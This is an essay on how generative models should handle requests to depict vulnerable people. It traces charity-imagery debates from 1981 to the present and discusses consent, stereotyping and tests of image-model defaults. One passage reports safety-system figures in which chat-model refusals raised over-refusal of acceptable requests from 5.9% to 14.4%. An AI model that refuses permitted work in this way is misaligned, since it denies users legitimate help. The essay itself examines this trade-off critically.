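# How generative models should handle requests to depict real vulnerable people

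## What the question is, and the charity debates behind it

Generative models produce pictures or text on request. People use them to depict refugees, hungry children, survivors of abuse, disabled people and the dead, and AI companies have to decide how their models should respond. Charities spent about forty years on an older version of this problem, debating what an organisation may show in a photograph of someone in distress, who has to agree to it, and what audiences learn from it.

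The question covers requests like these three. A fundraiser at a small charity asks an image model for a photorealistic picture of a hungry child for a winter appeal. Someone else uploads a photo of a homeless man who sleeps near their office and asks the model to make him thinner and put a cardboard sign in his hands. A newsletter editor asks a chatbot for a first-person story about a fictional woman who fled Sudan.

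The homeless man is an identifiable person, meaning a real individual, living or dead, whom viewers or acquaintances could recognise from the output. People who walk past him every morning may recognise him in the edited picture, which shows him begging with a sign he never held. The child and the refugee are representative depictions, which are invented people shown as examples of a real group. Because the child is invented, she can't give permission or be recognised in the street. But the appeal will still shape what readers think hungry children and their families are like, and that affects real families.

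A request for an invented person can turn out to depict a real, identifiable one. If the newsletter editor pastes in a refugee client's case notes and asks only for a new name, the client's neighbours may still know whose story it is.

### What a model can do, and where developers decide it

A model that receives the fundraiser's request can:

- comply, and draw the child as asked;
- change the content, for instance by adding a parent or a clinic, with or without telling the user;
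- ask a question first, such as which country the appeal concerns (or, for the homeless man, whether he has agreed);
- add a label, which may be disclosure that viewers can see, such as a caption stating that the picture is AI-generated, or provenance marking, a watermark or metadata in the file that records that a model made it;
- decline.

Several of these combine easily. For example, a charity with its own image policy can write that policy into the model's instructions. Default behaviour is what the model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given further instructions, so it applies to everyone who has no such policy.

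Developers shape the default at several points, starting with training data. OpenAI, which documents its image systems well enough to serve as an example, trained its 2023 image model on captioned pictures from public and licensed sources, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). What such a model draws for "refugee" therefore starts from the pictures people have captioned with that word, and charities have presumably supplied many of them. Developers then fine-tune a chat model by training it further on examples or ratings they choose, which teaches it when to go ahead, ask or refuse.

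Some systems also use automatic prompt rewriting, in which software expands a short request before the image model draws anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a reasoning step that can turn "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". A user who types "hungry child" leaves the software to choose the child's country, clothes, surroundings and company.

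OpenAI runs classifiers that refuse some requests before they reach the image model. A separate monitor, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, checks the text and pictures users submit and the finished picture. The system also automatically attaches provenance metadata in a format called C2PA, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules.

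A filter of this kind can only block a picture or let it through. Any other response, such as asking who the homeless man is or suggesting that the child's mother be drawn beside her, has to come from the chat model. But giving the chat model more power to refuse can also lead to more refusals of acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator, introduced in March 2025, that could produce photorealistic output and transform uploaded pictures, the two abilities that the homeless man's request needs. In tests on that generator, OpenAI (2025) found that with filters alone 4.5% of results broke its policies and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, violations fell to 2.9%, but over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, rose to 14.4%. The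 test conversations came from people who were trying to get round the safeguards, so an ordinary fundraiser would meet different rates. The results still suggest a trade-off between preventing violations and accepting harmless requests, and a request for a picture of a suffering child for a legitimate appeal can easily resemble a harmful one.

### Famine appeals and their critics

The dispute over charity pictures began before the famine that made it famous. In June 1981 the magazine *New Internationalist* published "Merchants of Misery", by the Danish aid worker Jorgen Lissner. *Development pornography* (2014), a later account by the magazine, says Lissner accused aid agencies of "social pornography". Lissner argued that their appeals stripped starving black children of dignity and showed them as helpless objects without any social or historical setting. Lissner also noticed a double standard,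 because fundraisers for children's charities at home already treated such pictures as unacceptable. Critics today use "poverty porn" to mean pictures or stories that undermine the subject's dignity by displaying suffering to arouse pity and donations.

Fundraisers kept using distressing images after Lissner's article. In October 1984 British television broadcast Michael Buerk's report on the famine in Ethiopia, and the singer Bob Geldof responded with a charity single that raised an estimated £8 million. The Live Aid concert followed in July 1985. SOFII's *Live Aid*, a page from an online archive of fundraising campaigns, gives an estimated television audience of about two billion. The concert project raised more than $100 million, according to Clark (2005) in *Imaging Famine*, the notes to a London exhibition on famine photography. Save the Children's annual income grew from £9 million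 to over £90 million during the 1980s. Pictures cannot explain all of that growth, but anyone who wants charities to give up distressing images has to take sums like these into account.

Some of the organisations that had raised the money later examined the pictures they had shown. Oxfam and other European non-governmental organisations (NGOs) joined with African groups, from Senegal and Zimbabwe among other countries, in an inquiry called *Images of Africa*. In British aid appeals, about 60% of the photographs showed victims, mostly women and children. In British educational material, 95% showed Africans as active people taking part in development. The charities knew how to make the second kind of picture but kept it for a small audience because, as the British researchers found, people gave far more in that short period when they saw famine victims.

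The inquiry found that news photographers consistently shot from above and in close-up, with no eye contact and little background, so that people looked apathetic and alone. When researchers in Denmark, West Germany and Britain showed people a set of photographs, respondents chose a mother with a sick child as the most typical picture of Africa and ranked political rallies and town streets among the least typical. Some samples were small (54 school pupils in Denmark, 75 in Britain), but the national teams used different methods and got similar results. In the British report, Nikki van der Gaag and Cathy Nash (1987) concluded that television and advertising had shaped an image of the whole continent as uniform and victimised.

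The African half of the inquiry is less often cited, but I think it contains the strongest evidence against the appeal pictures, because it bears on their accuracy. After a total crop failure, outside aid supplied only 10–30% of the food needed by the Zimbabwean families who received it. The rest came from their own reserves, relatives in the cities and neighbours. Villagers could list as many as twenty warning signs of drought and prepared when they saw them. A picture of a person waiting passively for a sack of grain left most of this out.

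### What the codes require

European NGOs adopted a code of conduct in April 1989 that cited the inquiry in its preamble. The NGDO-EU Liaison Committee's *Code of Conduct Images and Messages Relating to the Third World* (1989) says that emotive campaigns had "undeniably saved thousands of lives" before listing what to avoid. A shorter code replaced it, and Dóchas, the Irish association of development NGOs, published its version as the *Code of Conduct on Images and Messages* (2006). The text was presented to CONCORD, the European confederation, in October 2006 and approved in June 2007, according to CONCORD's *Code of Conduct on Images and Messages* (2012).

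| | 1989 code | 2006 code |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Present all people as human beings, with enough of their social, cultural and economic setting to preserve identity and dignity; show their ability to take responsibility for themselves | Base every choice of picture on respect for the dignity of the people concerned; represent the wider context truthfully |
| Consent | No mention of permission from the person photographed; consult Southern partner organisations on all messages | Use pictures and stories with the subject's "full understanding, participation and permission", or a parent's or guardian's; record whether subjects wish to be named or identifiable |
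| Stereotype | Avoid "apocalyptic or pathetic" images, idyllic ones, and any that generalise, fuel prejudice or foster a sense of Northern superiority | Avoid images that potentially stereotype, sensationalise or discriminate |

These codes allow sad pictures, though people often remember them as a ban. The 1989 drafters also objected to idyllic images, which they said do not reflect reality. The Irish signatories of 2006 wrote that images of extreme poverty and distress "cannot be ignored", and that ignoring them would go against the spirit of the code. If the fundraiser asked for a picture of a hungry child and an image model quietly produced a smiling one instead, it would be breaking both codes.

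The consent clause assumes there is a person who can be asked, so it fits the three requests very unevenly. Consent is the central issue for the homeless man, because the user who uploads his photo cannot agree to the edit for him. With the invented child there is nobody to ask, and a model satisfies the clause only trivially, since no real subject is wronged. The clauses on dignity and stereotype still apply fully to synthetic images (pictures made wholly or partly by a generative model), because they concern what viewers see.

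Neither code had much force. In 2013 Partos, the Dutch association of development NGOs, received a complaint about Save the Children's television appeals, one of which showed several emaciated children. The complaints committee took no action, noting that the sector encouraged NGOs to follow the European code but did not require them to, as New Internationalist reported with some bitterness.

### The legacy of Live Aid, and an apology

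Voluntary Service Overseas (VSO), a British charity that sends volunteers abroad, tried to measure the lasting effect of the famine pictures. It polled more than 1,000 people in November 2001 and published the results as *The Live Aid Legacy*. According to Boggan (2002), in *Live Aid 'is reinforcing bleak view of Africa's legacy*, 80% of the British public strongly associated the developing world with "doom-laden images of famine, disaster and Western aid", and 74% believed that these countries depended on Western money and knowledge to progress. VSO described a relationship of powerful giver and grateful receiver. According to Foreign Policy Blogs' *The Live Aid Legacy (through British eyes)* (2010), VSO also found that people who heard a different account were often angry at having been misled, and that 55% wanted television to show more of these countries' everyday life, history and culture.

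The poll is good evidence that the stereotype existed in 2001 but weak evidence about its cause, because VSO ran it sixteen years after the concert and Britons had also watched sixteen years of news in between. Clark asked whether it was reasonable to blame Live Aid, then asked a harder question: what if pictures of starving children remain the most effective at moving people to act? By then, many agencies had adopted policies against "negative" imagery, and some already had doubts about them. In *Breaking the Live Aid legacy*, Kirk (2011) wrote that most people in Britain still thought about global poverty much as they had in 1985.

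The argument of the 1980s was mostly about stereotype, whereas the 2022 scandal at Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, was about identifiable photographs it had published of one girl, a 16-year-old rape survivor in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. After protests on social media and an open letter, MSF removed the pictures and apologised, and in May it filed a serious incident report with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, according to Civil Society's *Médecins Sans Frontières reports serious incident after 'problematic' images criticised*.

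MSF's president explained that the girl had come forward to tell her story and had consented to the photographer, with support from medical and psychological staff. She was an orphan, so no parent or guardian could advise her. MSF decided that her consent was not enough. Under its revised rules, people under 18 cannot give informed consent on their own, and staff must change the name and obscure the face of any minor who has suffered abuse. Informed consent means agreement given freely by someone who understands how, where and for how long their image or story will be used, and MSF admitted that it often could not have guaranteed anyone that understanding. MSF's *Re-adjusting the focus* concedes that once a news agency posts patients' pictures, the charity and the agency both "instantly lose control over their circulation and use". Photo agencies were offering some pictures of children in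 MSF clinics for sale as art prints.

MSF also searched its own archive of nearly 200,000 items, using criteria that included nudity, stereotyping, security risk and lack of dignity (MSF, 2022). By the end of 2022 its staff had marked 10,000 images as potentially problematic. The charity has since criticised its "white savior" pictures, which show a white helper as the active figure while Black or brown people passively receive help. Such pictures misrepresent MSF, because four out of five of its staff work in the country where MSF hired them, according to MSF South Asia's *From Distance to Solidarity*.

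Consent is the hard part of this case for a model. A user who uploads a photo of a real person may say, perhaps truthfully, that the person agreed. But even MSF, which had staff in the room with the girl, later judged that it should have hidden her face.

### How far the pictures have changed

Two counts of recent charity images show fairly consistently that the worst pictures have become rare, but the kinds of people depicted have hardly changed.

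Abhishek Bhati, a political scientist at Bowling Green State University, studied 320 fundraising photographs that 32 of the largest international charities operating in the United States used on Facebook in March 2017. He wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many Global Charities Refrain From 'Poverty Porn' Imagery to Raise Money* (2021) that crying and visibly malnourished children had given way to many more smiling ones. But about half of the photos showed only children, as if nobody were looking after them, and another quarter showed mothers with young children and no men. Only 4% seemed to include two parents from the same family. The charities tended to blur the background and emphasise the children's eyes, and the girls were usually looking at the ground.

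For *Charity Representations of Distant Others*, Adesina and Girling (2025) gave small donations to nine large charities in Britain and collected all the post the charities sent them for a year from March 2021, which came to 31 packs with 589 images. They judged only four images (0.7%) "pitiful", against 11% of the newspaper adverts in their earlier study. Africa supplied 51% of all the images and 72% of Christian Aid's, though only half of the countries where Christian Aid worked were African. The researchers also coded whether people were doing something or having something done for them. Of the 87 images of a mother and child from the global South, 76 showed them as passive. Children from rich countries appeared in six images, all of which showed them raising money.

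The fall from 11% to under 1% probably overstates how much the charities changed. Five of the nine had placed no newspaper adverts in the earlier study, so the two figures describe different organisations. The packs also went to people who had already given, and included welcome letters and magazines, where a charity has less need to shock than in an advert aimed at strangers. Four charities sent only one pack each, while Tearfund accounted for 168 images. Adesina and Girling also acknowledge that coders can differ on what counts as "pitiful". These problems affect the passivity figures less, since the newspaper study found the same pattern. All 66 of its images of a mother and child from the global South were passive. The University of East Anglia noted that only one of the study's 541 images showed a whole family.

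Many people in the sector nevertheless thought the principle was settled. Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, wrote that after years of scandal the debate had seemed to be over. Researchers then reported in *The Lancet Global Health* that health organisations were using AI to generate the same kind of pictures, a practice soon nicknamed "poverty porn 2.0". Because no child had been photographed, there was no child whose consent anyone could demand.

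## Arguments about who is wronged by a synthetic picture

A synthetic picture of a hungry child in a fundraising appeal cannot hurt the child, because she does not exist. It can still affect the families she represents, the donors who see the appeal, the photographer who might have taken a real picture, and the people whose old photographs were used to train the model to depict hunger. Critics and defenders of synthetic images often fail to address each other's arguments because they are thinking of different groups.

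### The person in the picture and the people in the training data

The homeless man has an interest in who sees his face and in what a picture shows him doing. An edit can wrong him even if it flatters him or he never hears about it, because a stranger has decided how he will look to people who know him. An invented child has no such interest, so this wrong largely disappears. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages that health organisations see in pictures of invented people: they protect the anonymity of vulnerable people, need no informed consent from a sitter, and take minutes to make, whereas a photoshoot takes days to organise and can cost thousands of dollars. The University of East Anglia adds that they could spare some people the renewed trauma of posing for a campaign.

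The gain is clearest where exposure is dangerous. In 2023 the Dutch arm of the children's charity Plan International released a video against child marriage with AI-generated images of a girl with a black eye and a pregnant teenager. A real girl shown in the video would have had to keep living among people who had seen it. The charity said it wanted to safeguard "the privacy and dignity of real girls", according to Down (2025) in the Guardian report *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*.

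The people in the training data are real. Developers say little about what they collect, but Alenichev and colleagues presume that image models learned from the work of thousands of photographers and artists. Feeding America, a network of food banks, used real people's photos in an unusually direct way. For an advertising campaign, it took more than a thousand photos of people struggling with hunger from its members' archives and used AI to generate a single face from them, LBBOnline reported. Someone who lets a food bank photograph her for its newsletter has not agreed to have her features used in a national advertisement, even if no viewer could recognize her. Hardly anyone photographed before these models existed could have given informed consent to having their picture used this way.

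This complaint applies just as strongly when the pictured child is invented. But the wrong happens when a developer collects the photographs, and declining the fundraiser's request does not help the people in them. The complaint also applies equally to a picture of a child at a birthday party, so it gives a model little reason to treat requests for pictures of hungry children differently from requests for pictures of happy ones. It is therefore an argument about how developers should gather data and whom they should pay. The exception is an output that reproduces a recognisable face from a training photograph, since that face belongs to an identifiable person.

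### What counts as harm to a group

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning distinguish two kinds of harm. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how users experience an image model's output, traces the distinction to Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Allocational harm deprives people of opportunities or resources, such as a loan. Representational harm comes from unfair depictions that create or reinforce false stereotypes about a group.

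*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) divides the second kind into five types, which Katzman and colleagues had introduced for software that tags photographs:

- denying people the opportunity to self-identify, by imposing a category on them without their consent (a caption that calls a man "homeless", for instance);
- reifying a group, by presenting a link between certain looks and the group as natural;
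- stereotyping, by using oversimplified beliefs that reproduce a harmful hierarchy;
- erasing, by failing to recognise the group's members, attributes or objects;
- demeaning, by casting the group as lower in status and less deserving of respect.

A picture of an invented person, such as a refugee, can do all of these except the first, because an invented person has no identity of her own to declare.

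Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, found such definitions too loose for measurement and proposed stricter ones. Speech act theory, from the philosophy of language, separates the words a speaker says, what the speaker does by saying them, and their effects on the world. On this account, a system's output does representational harm when one of its effects is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status or resources than others. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a sign of authentic membership. Corvi and colleagues wrote about text, but the definition fits pictures well. If every picture of a refugee shows rags and a blank stare, viewers start to suspect that a refugee with a degree and a good phone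 is a fraud.

Corvi and colleagues also count flattering stereotypes, including "inspiration porn", which glorifies disabled people. A model therefore can't avoid the problem by showing someone smiling instead of crying. More controversially, they hold that the entrenchment happens when the model produces the picture, before the picture has changed anyone's beliefs. This is hard to accept when a user deletes the image at once, since nobody's standing has changed, but easier when the image is in an appeal sent to thousands of homes. The view also has a practical advantage, because a developer can assess an output without first finding out how it affected public opinion.

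The stereotyping objection is stronger when the child in the picture doesn't exist. A defender of the fundraiser might answer that a picture of one hungry child isn't a claim about the whole group. That is a reasonable reply for a photograph, because the photographer can say that this particular girl was hungry on that day. A picture of an invented child can be true or false only about the group she stands for.

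Scale strengthens the argument further, because a model's defaults affect every request that leaves the details open, while one photographer's taste affects only one set of pictures. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants from the global South asked image models for everyday scenes from their own areas, such as streets, homes and workplaces, and got pictures of dirt and poverty. So did a prompt about a boy in the Indian state of Jharkhand going to study high-school physics.

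### Viewers, witnesses and photographers

A donor who sees a photorealistic picture of a child in a charity appeal will usually assume that the child exists, that a photographer met her, and that children live like this where the charity works. If the picture is synthetic, the first two beliefs are false, though the third may still be true. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* describes a University of East Anglia study in which more than one in ten AI-generated charity images carried no acknowledgement of their origin. The researchers warned that people might give money because of fabricated evidence that they took to be documentary. Donors are wronged in this way only because the child does not exist, and disclosing that the image is synthetic removes most of the wrong if the donor sees the disclosure.

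Amnesty International was criticised for using AI-generated images of police violence in Colombia, even though it labelled them as synthetic. One showed riot police holding a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Amnesty had wanted to avoid exposing real protesters. Critics said the images could confuse people despite the label and, above all, put Amnesty's credibility at risk. Amnesty withdrew them. Labelled synthetic images are riskier for an organisation that has to prove abuses happened than for a furniture charity.

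Synthetic pictures can wrong real witnesses by making their evidence easier to dismiss. The Red Cross and the advertising agency Ogilvy built a campaign around this worry. The campaign, described in Ogilvy's *Not Generated by AI*, opens with what look like prompts for an image generator, then reveals that the pictures are real photographs. Reda Sadki leads an AI programme for health workers at The Geneva Learning Foundation, which collects photographs from immunisation staff every year and also illustrates its social media posts with AI images. *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, an account of a panel in February 2026, reports his fear that the public will come to doubt the staff's photographs.

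Witnesses can also lose the chance to be heard. *The Ethics of Using AI in Fundraising*, from the fundraising think tank Rogare, warns that automated messages could keep communities from telling their own stories. Photographers in the countries concerned lose commissions, and the pictures lose some of the local knowledge that, according to Adesina and Girling, helps to reduce colonial depictions.

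The strength of this objection depends on whether anyone would have hired the photographer and what the client would have asked for. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, told the same panel that photographers in global health had worked for decades as a "generative engine", reproducing familiar images of suffering to a client's brief. Charities now face demands to publish their prompts, and Alenichev suspected that they would be very uncomfortable publishing the briefs they gave photographers.

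### The case against "poverty porn 2.0"

Alenichev is also the most prominent critic of synthetic charity images. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) gave the practice its nickname in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a two-page comment in *The Lancet Global Health*. Alenichev, who had collected more than 100 examples, told the Guardian that organisations use synthetic pictures to save money and to avoid having to "bother with consent". He said the pictures are heavily racialised and repeat a visual grammar of poverty, with empty plates and cracked earth. He warned that they then spread across the internet, where developers may collect them to train the next models, which would amplify the prejudice.

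In *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*, a hostile article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins explains the "2.0". Wilkins argues that the older pictures sold donors the fantasy that their gift would solve the problem, and that the new ones also invent the person who is suffering.

The remark about consent is weaker than it sounds, because skipping a consent form wrongs nobody when there is no sitter. But asking for consent usefully required someone from the charity to meet at least one member of the group, who could object to the picture, whereas a fundraiser can type a prompt without meeting any of them. The point about future training data is more serious, although how serious depends on how many of these images developers collect and whether they filter them out. Provenance marking would make the filtering easier.

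Sadki accepts nearly everything Alenichev says about the pictures but blames the sector's "colonial mindset". At the panel he argued that an organisation with such a mindset gets the same picture from a $2,000-a-day photographer as from a $50-a-month subscription. *The Use and Creation of Photographic Imagery in Global Health* partly supports him, since it makes the familiar complaints about pity and demeaning treatment against real photographs. The stereotyping argument therefore applies to certain pictures however people make them. AI changes the price, and Sadki concedes that it has made the old impulse cheaper and easier to act on. Health Action International took a similar position in *Poverty Porn and AI*, which held that using AI to save money was defensible at a time of deep funding cuts but repeating the old stereotypes was not.

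In *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* (2025), Gareth Benest of the International Broadcasting Trust argues that synthetic stock pictures objectify whole communities even when they show nobody real and are clearly labelled. He wants charities to stop buying them altogether. Yet he praises two AI campaigns, one a set of paintings of environmental collapse for WWF and the other a project with women who have incurable breast cancer. His underlying objection seems to be to pictures made carelessly and without involving the people they depict.

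### Furniture Bank's campaign

The best-known defence of synthetic pictures comes from Furniture Bank, a Toronto charity that gives donated furniture to people coming out of crisis. Its clients may have a flat but no beds or table, and donors never see this kind of poverty because it happens indoors. Furniture Bank's *#AIForGood*, the text of its 2022 campaign, asks how a charity could get families to pose with their children asleep on piles of clothes, and answers, "We can't, and we won't."

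In November 2022, Furniture Bank sent its donors a postcard with AI-generated images for a campaign it called "The Picture Isn't Real, But The Reality Is". Dan Kershaw, the charity's executive director, told the CharityVillage podcast *AI for Impact* that the material came from more than 40 pages of families' stories, which the charity kept anonymous. In *Compared to What?*, his later reply to critics, Kershaw said that clients had written the stories themselves and submitted them voluntarily. Staff took key words from clients' experiences, such as "bare walls" and "children doing homework on the floor", and put them into an image generator, according to the charity's *The reality behind closed doors*. The charity spent $600, compared with estimates of about $60,000 for a conventional photo campaign.

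This is hard to fault on privacy, and the title corrects exactly the beliefs that are false because the image is synthetic, while confirming the one that is true. Kershaw complains that every source that treats the campaign as an ethical problem omits the title. He is right that the omission is unfair, but it also exposes a weakness in his method, because anyone who reproduces the picture can leave the title off.

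The campaign is weaker on stereotyping. The key words describe a room but not the people who live in it, so the software strongly influenced the family's race, clothes and expressions. Kershaw examined the images' racial composition in an audit of the campaign's bias, published in January 2026, and admits that he had not looked at this carefully enough before. The charity's policy, adopted in May 2023, rules out AI video of clients' experiences and AI images as substitutes for real photos of its clients, programmes or staff.

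### "Compared to what?"

Kershaw replies that his critics should judge a synthetic picture against what the charity would have done without it. For Furniture Bank, he says, the choice was "between AI images and nothing", because it had never photographed clients in crisis and its earlier pictures showed only bare rooms.

The 2022 campaign text gives a different history: "For years we've been reliant on families who offered photos of their reality". Both accounts could be true if the families sent pictures of empty rooms. Even so, the charity could instead have used photographs that clients offered. Offering a photograph is a strong form of consent, unless people who needed a bed felt unable to say no.

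Kershaw also leaves out drawings. A charity already using an image model can request a charcoal sketch as easily as a photorealistic image, and at the same cost, so the $60,000 estimate is no argument for photorealism. A sketch protects clients equally well and doesn't suggest that a camera was present, though it can be just as stereotyped. The remaining argument for photorealism is that it may raise more money, which experiments could test.

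It is still worth asking what a synthetic picture replaces, and the answer differs between campaigns. Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, describes how Charity Right, a British food charity, tested AI images against the work of its own team of skilled photographers. The alternative there was plainly a photograph, and the photographers had something to lose. Jumbert (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, mentions AI images of detention centres off the coast of Australia. Where the authorities keep cameras out, the alternative is a drawing or nothing, and a synthetic image based on detainees' accounts may be the nearest thing to a view inside. Photographs were impossible for Breast Cancer Now's "Gallery of Hope", the project that Benest admired, because it showed women with incurable cancer in the futures they imagined having if they had more time.

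The United Nations had a weaker justification for a video it posted in 2024, which included AI-generated testimony from a Burundian woman describing how three men raped her and left her to die in 1993. Nobody could go back and film the civil war, but real survivors of sexual violence could have testified in place of the artificial voice, with their names changed and faces hidden if they wished. The UN removed the video after the Guardian asked about it, and said that it blended real footage with "near-real" generated content.

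Kershaw's question also applies when a model declines. A fundraiser it turns away may hire a photographer, use no picture, or go to a stock library. In October 2025 Adobe was selling licences for a synthetic picture captioned "Asian children swim in a river full of waste" for about £60. A refusal that leads the fundraiser to buy such a picture protects nobody, and the model would have done more for the group by drawing the child with her family and a recognisable home.

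### Whether a group can consent

If stereotyping wrongs a group, the group can't give permission in the way the homeless man can. Refugees have no membership list and no procedure for deciding anything together, and they disagree about how they want to appear.

Several people and organisations could speak for part of a group, but each has a weakness. The 1989 European code told charities to consult partner organisations in the South, but these partners may depend on the charity's money. Local approval of a picture can therefore reflect what outsiders will pay for. In a 2024 commentary, Alenichev and colleagues describe how some African organisations re-enact a stereotypical "Africa" because tourists and foreign institutions expect it, a practice scholars call autoexoticism.

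A sitter's willingness to pose doesn't show that a picture is fair, either. Duncan McNicholl, a member of Engineers Without Borders Canada, photographed acquaintances in Malawi twice, once "dressed very poorly" and once "dressed to kill", as The Society Pages reported. The same people willingly posed for both pictures, which suggest opposite things about Malawians.

Strictly requiring a group's approval would also give too much power to whoever claimed to speak for the group. A government that wanted to hide a famine could object to every picture of it in the name of its people's dignity.

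Co-creation, a more modest aim, means making the image or story with the people it depicts, who shape it and can reject it. Flickr Foundation's *Developing a New Research Method, Part 1* describes a project during the pandemic that sent disposable cameras to a Black youth group and asked its members to photograph moments of Black joy. Participants like these can't license pictures of everyone who resembles them, but they can notice false details, supply missing ones and reject an insulting result. A model should treat their approval as good evidence that a picture is fair. If a user says that the refugees depicted helped write the prompt, that claim makes the request more acceptable even though the model can't check it, but it doesn't make a demeaning picture fair.

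### When each argument counts against complying

A model can judge some of these conditions from the request and any uploaded picture. That material usually doesn't show whether the finished appeal will carry a label or whether the charity could have sent a photographer, so the model has to ask or guess.

| Argument | Counts against complying when | Has little force, or favours complying, when |
|---|---|---|
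| Privacy and likeness | Someone could recognise a real person in the output, including an "invented" one based on a single case | The person is truly invented, and the alternative is to photograph someone at risk |
| Stereotyping | The user's wording, or details that the model adds, make misery or helplessness the mark of the group | The picture shows a particular situation with its setting and relationships, even a distressing one |
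| Deception | The output looks like evidence or testimony, and its audience won't learn that a model made it | The audience will see the disclosure, or the style is openly drawn |
| Loss of a hearing | The output would replace a witness who is willing to speak or a photographer who could do the work | Nobody could safely take the picture, or the people depicted are making it themselves |
| Use of old photographs | The output reproduces a recognisable face from the training data | The output resembles nobody in particular, so the complaint applies equally to everything the model draws |

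## Tests of what image models draw when asked for people in need

The stereotyping argument depends on what models draw when a user leaves the details open, and on whether they draw something else when asked. Researchers have been testing both since 2023, at first by inspecting the results of a few prompts and more recently with benchmarks of thousands of images.

### Black doctors and white children

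In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse the white saviour image. They used Midjourney 5.1, an image generator known for photorealistic output, with prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but when asked for both together it almost always made the children Black. Alenichev estimated that it also made the doctors white in 22 of more than 350 images.

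Naming the food, vaccines or medicine the doctors were giving did not help. When the team asked for traditional African healers helping white children, 25 of 152 results showed white men in beads and bold prints. Only one image in the whole experiment showed a Black person tending a white child, and that child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces, which Alenichev called a caricature of African dress. Other prompts, such as "HIV patient receiving care", did not specify race, and 148 of the 150 HIV patients depicted were Black.

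The Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at Oxford, wrote that the team had unwittingly created hundreds of images of white saviours and Black suffering. The counts support the claim about Black suffering better than the one about white saviours, because the doctor was white in only about 6% of the images. Midjourney mostly followed the instruction about the doctor but failed to follow the one about the child.

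The 2024 follow-up by Alenichev and colleagues is a commentary with example pictures but no counts. One picture, from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", shows an elephant as the doctor. Alenichev and colleagues compare it with an airline's tweet that used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes, and argue that the elephant is a predictable result of the pictures people have already made. They therefore doubt that cleaning up datasets will solve much.

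*Can community-led AI transform humanitarian communication?* (2025), an article published by Bond, the British network of development NGOs, describes a rerun of three of the 2023 prompts in October 2024. It reports "measurable improvement" but gives no measurements, only pairs of pictures from before and after. The article attributes the improvement to better training data, but that is a guess, since Midjourney could also have changed how its software reads prompts.

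In December 2025 the Guardian reported on Nano Banana Pro, an image model Google had released the month before. In tens of attempts, the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" produced a white woman among Black children all but twice. Some pictures included unrequested charity logos, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a real charity's work. Google DeepMind says it evaluates the model for "representation" as well as safety. The prompt didn't specify the volunteer's race, so the white volunteer was the model's default. A user who asked for a Kenyan volunteer might have got one.

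Although these tests are small, they can establish a default this strong. If 28 pictures out of 30 showed a white woman, the true rate would very probably lie between 78% and 99%. The bigger problem is that the testers picked prompts they expected to produce a stereotype, then judged the pictures themselves, knowing what they had typed. That could easily bias their judgment of whether a child looks pitiful, though hardly of whether a volunteer is white. One striking prompt also can't establish how often ordinary requests go wrong, because fundraisers may type quite different words. And without real photographs with similar captions for comparison, the tests can't show whether a model exaggerates an existing stereotype or merely matches it.

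### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture appears. Training adjusts the model until the pictures it produces for a caption resemble training pictures with similar captions.

The prompt "Volunteer helps children in Africa" doesn't specify the volunteer's race, age or sex, or what is in the background. A picture has to show all of these, so the model fills them in with whatever usually accompanied such words in its training data. In less than a minute of searching online, Alenichev and colleagues found a volunteering website that advertised "rural villages" in Kenya and elephants as part of the "real Ghana experience". A participant in *Back to the Communities* (2025), an evaluation that drew on people from several regions, felt that a model's output echoed pictures from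 the UN and NGOs.

The output can also be more uniform than the training data. Many generators have a guidance setting that makes each picture match the prompt more closely but reduces variety. If 80% of the training pictures for some phrase show a white volunteer, the model may draw one 95% of the time.

Automatic prompt rewriting can add a stereotype before the image model starts. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for images of people of 206 nationalities doing each of five everyday activities. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 images, including some of athletic activities for which it was impractical. One of the models often added the word "traditional" when it revised the prompts. The word appeared in half of the revised prompts for images that showed traditional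 clothing and in 17% of the others.

Users can try to prevent all this by being explicit. But the 2023 prompts were hard for image models of that period because they described two people with different skin colours, and the models often attached an adjective to the wrong person. To distinguish this error from the effect of a stereotype, a test needs two equally complicated prompts, one that matches the stereotype and one that contradicts it.

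Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,831 scenes for *IMPLICIT-Bench*. Each scene has an open prompt, such as "a mover helping with relocation", and two explicit prompts, which in this case specify a man and a woman. For the open prompts, the image model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. In scenes where it had drawn the stereotype every time, it followed 97% of the explicit prompts that matched the stereotype but only 54% of those that contradicted it. When the researchers asked for a woman mover, every image they sampled showed a man. That scene has only one person, so the model can't have confused one person with another.

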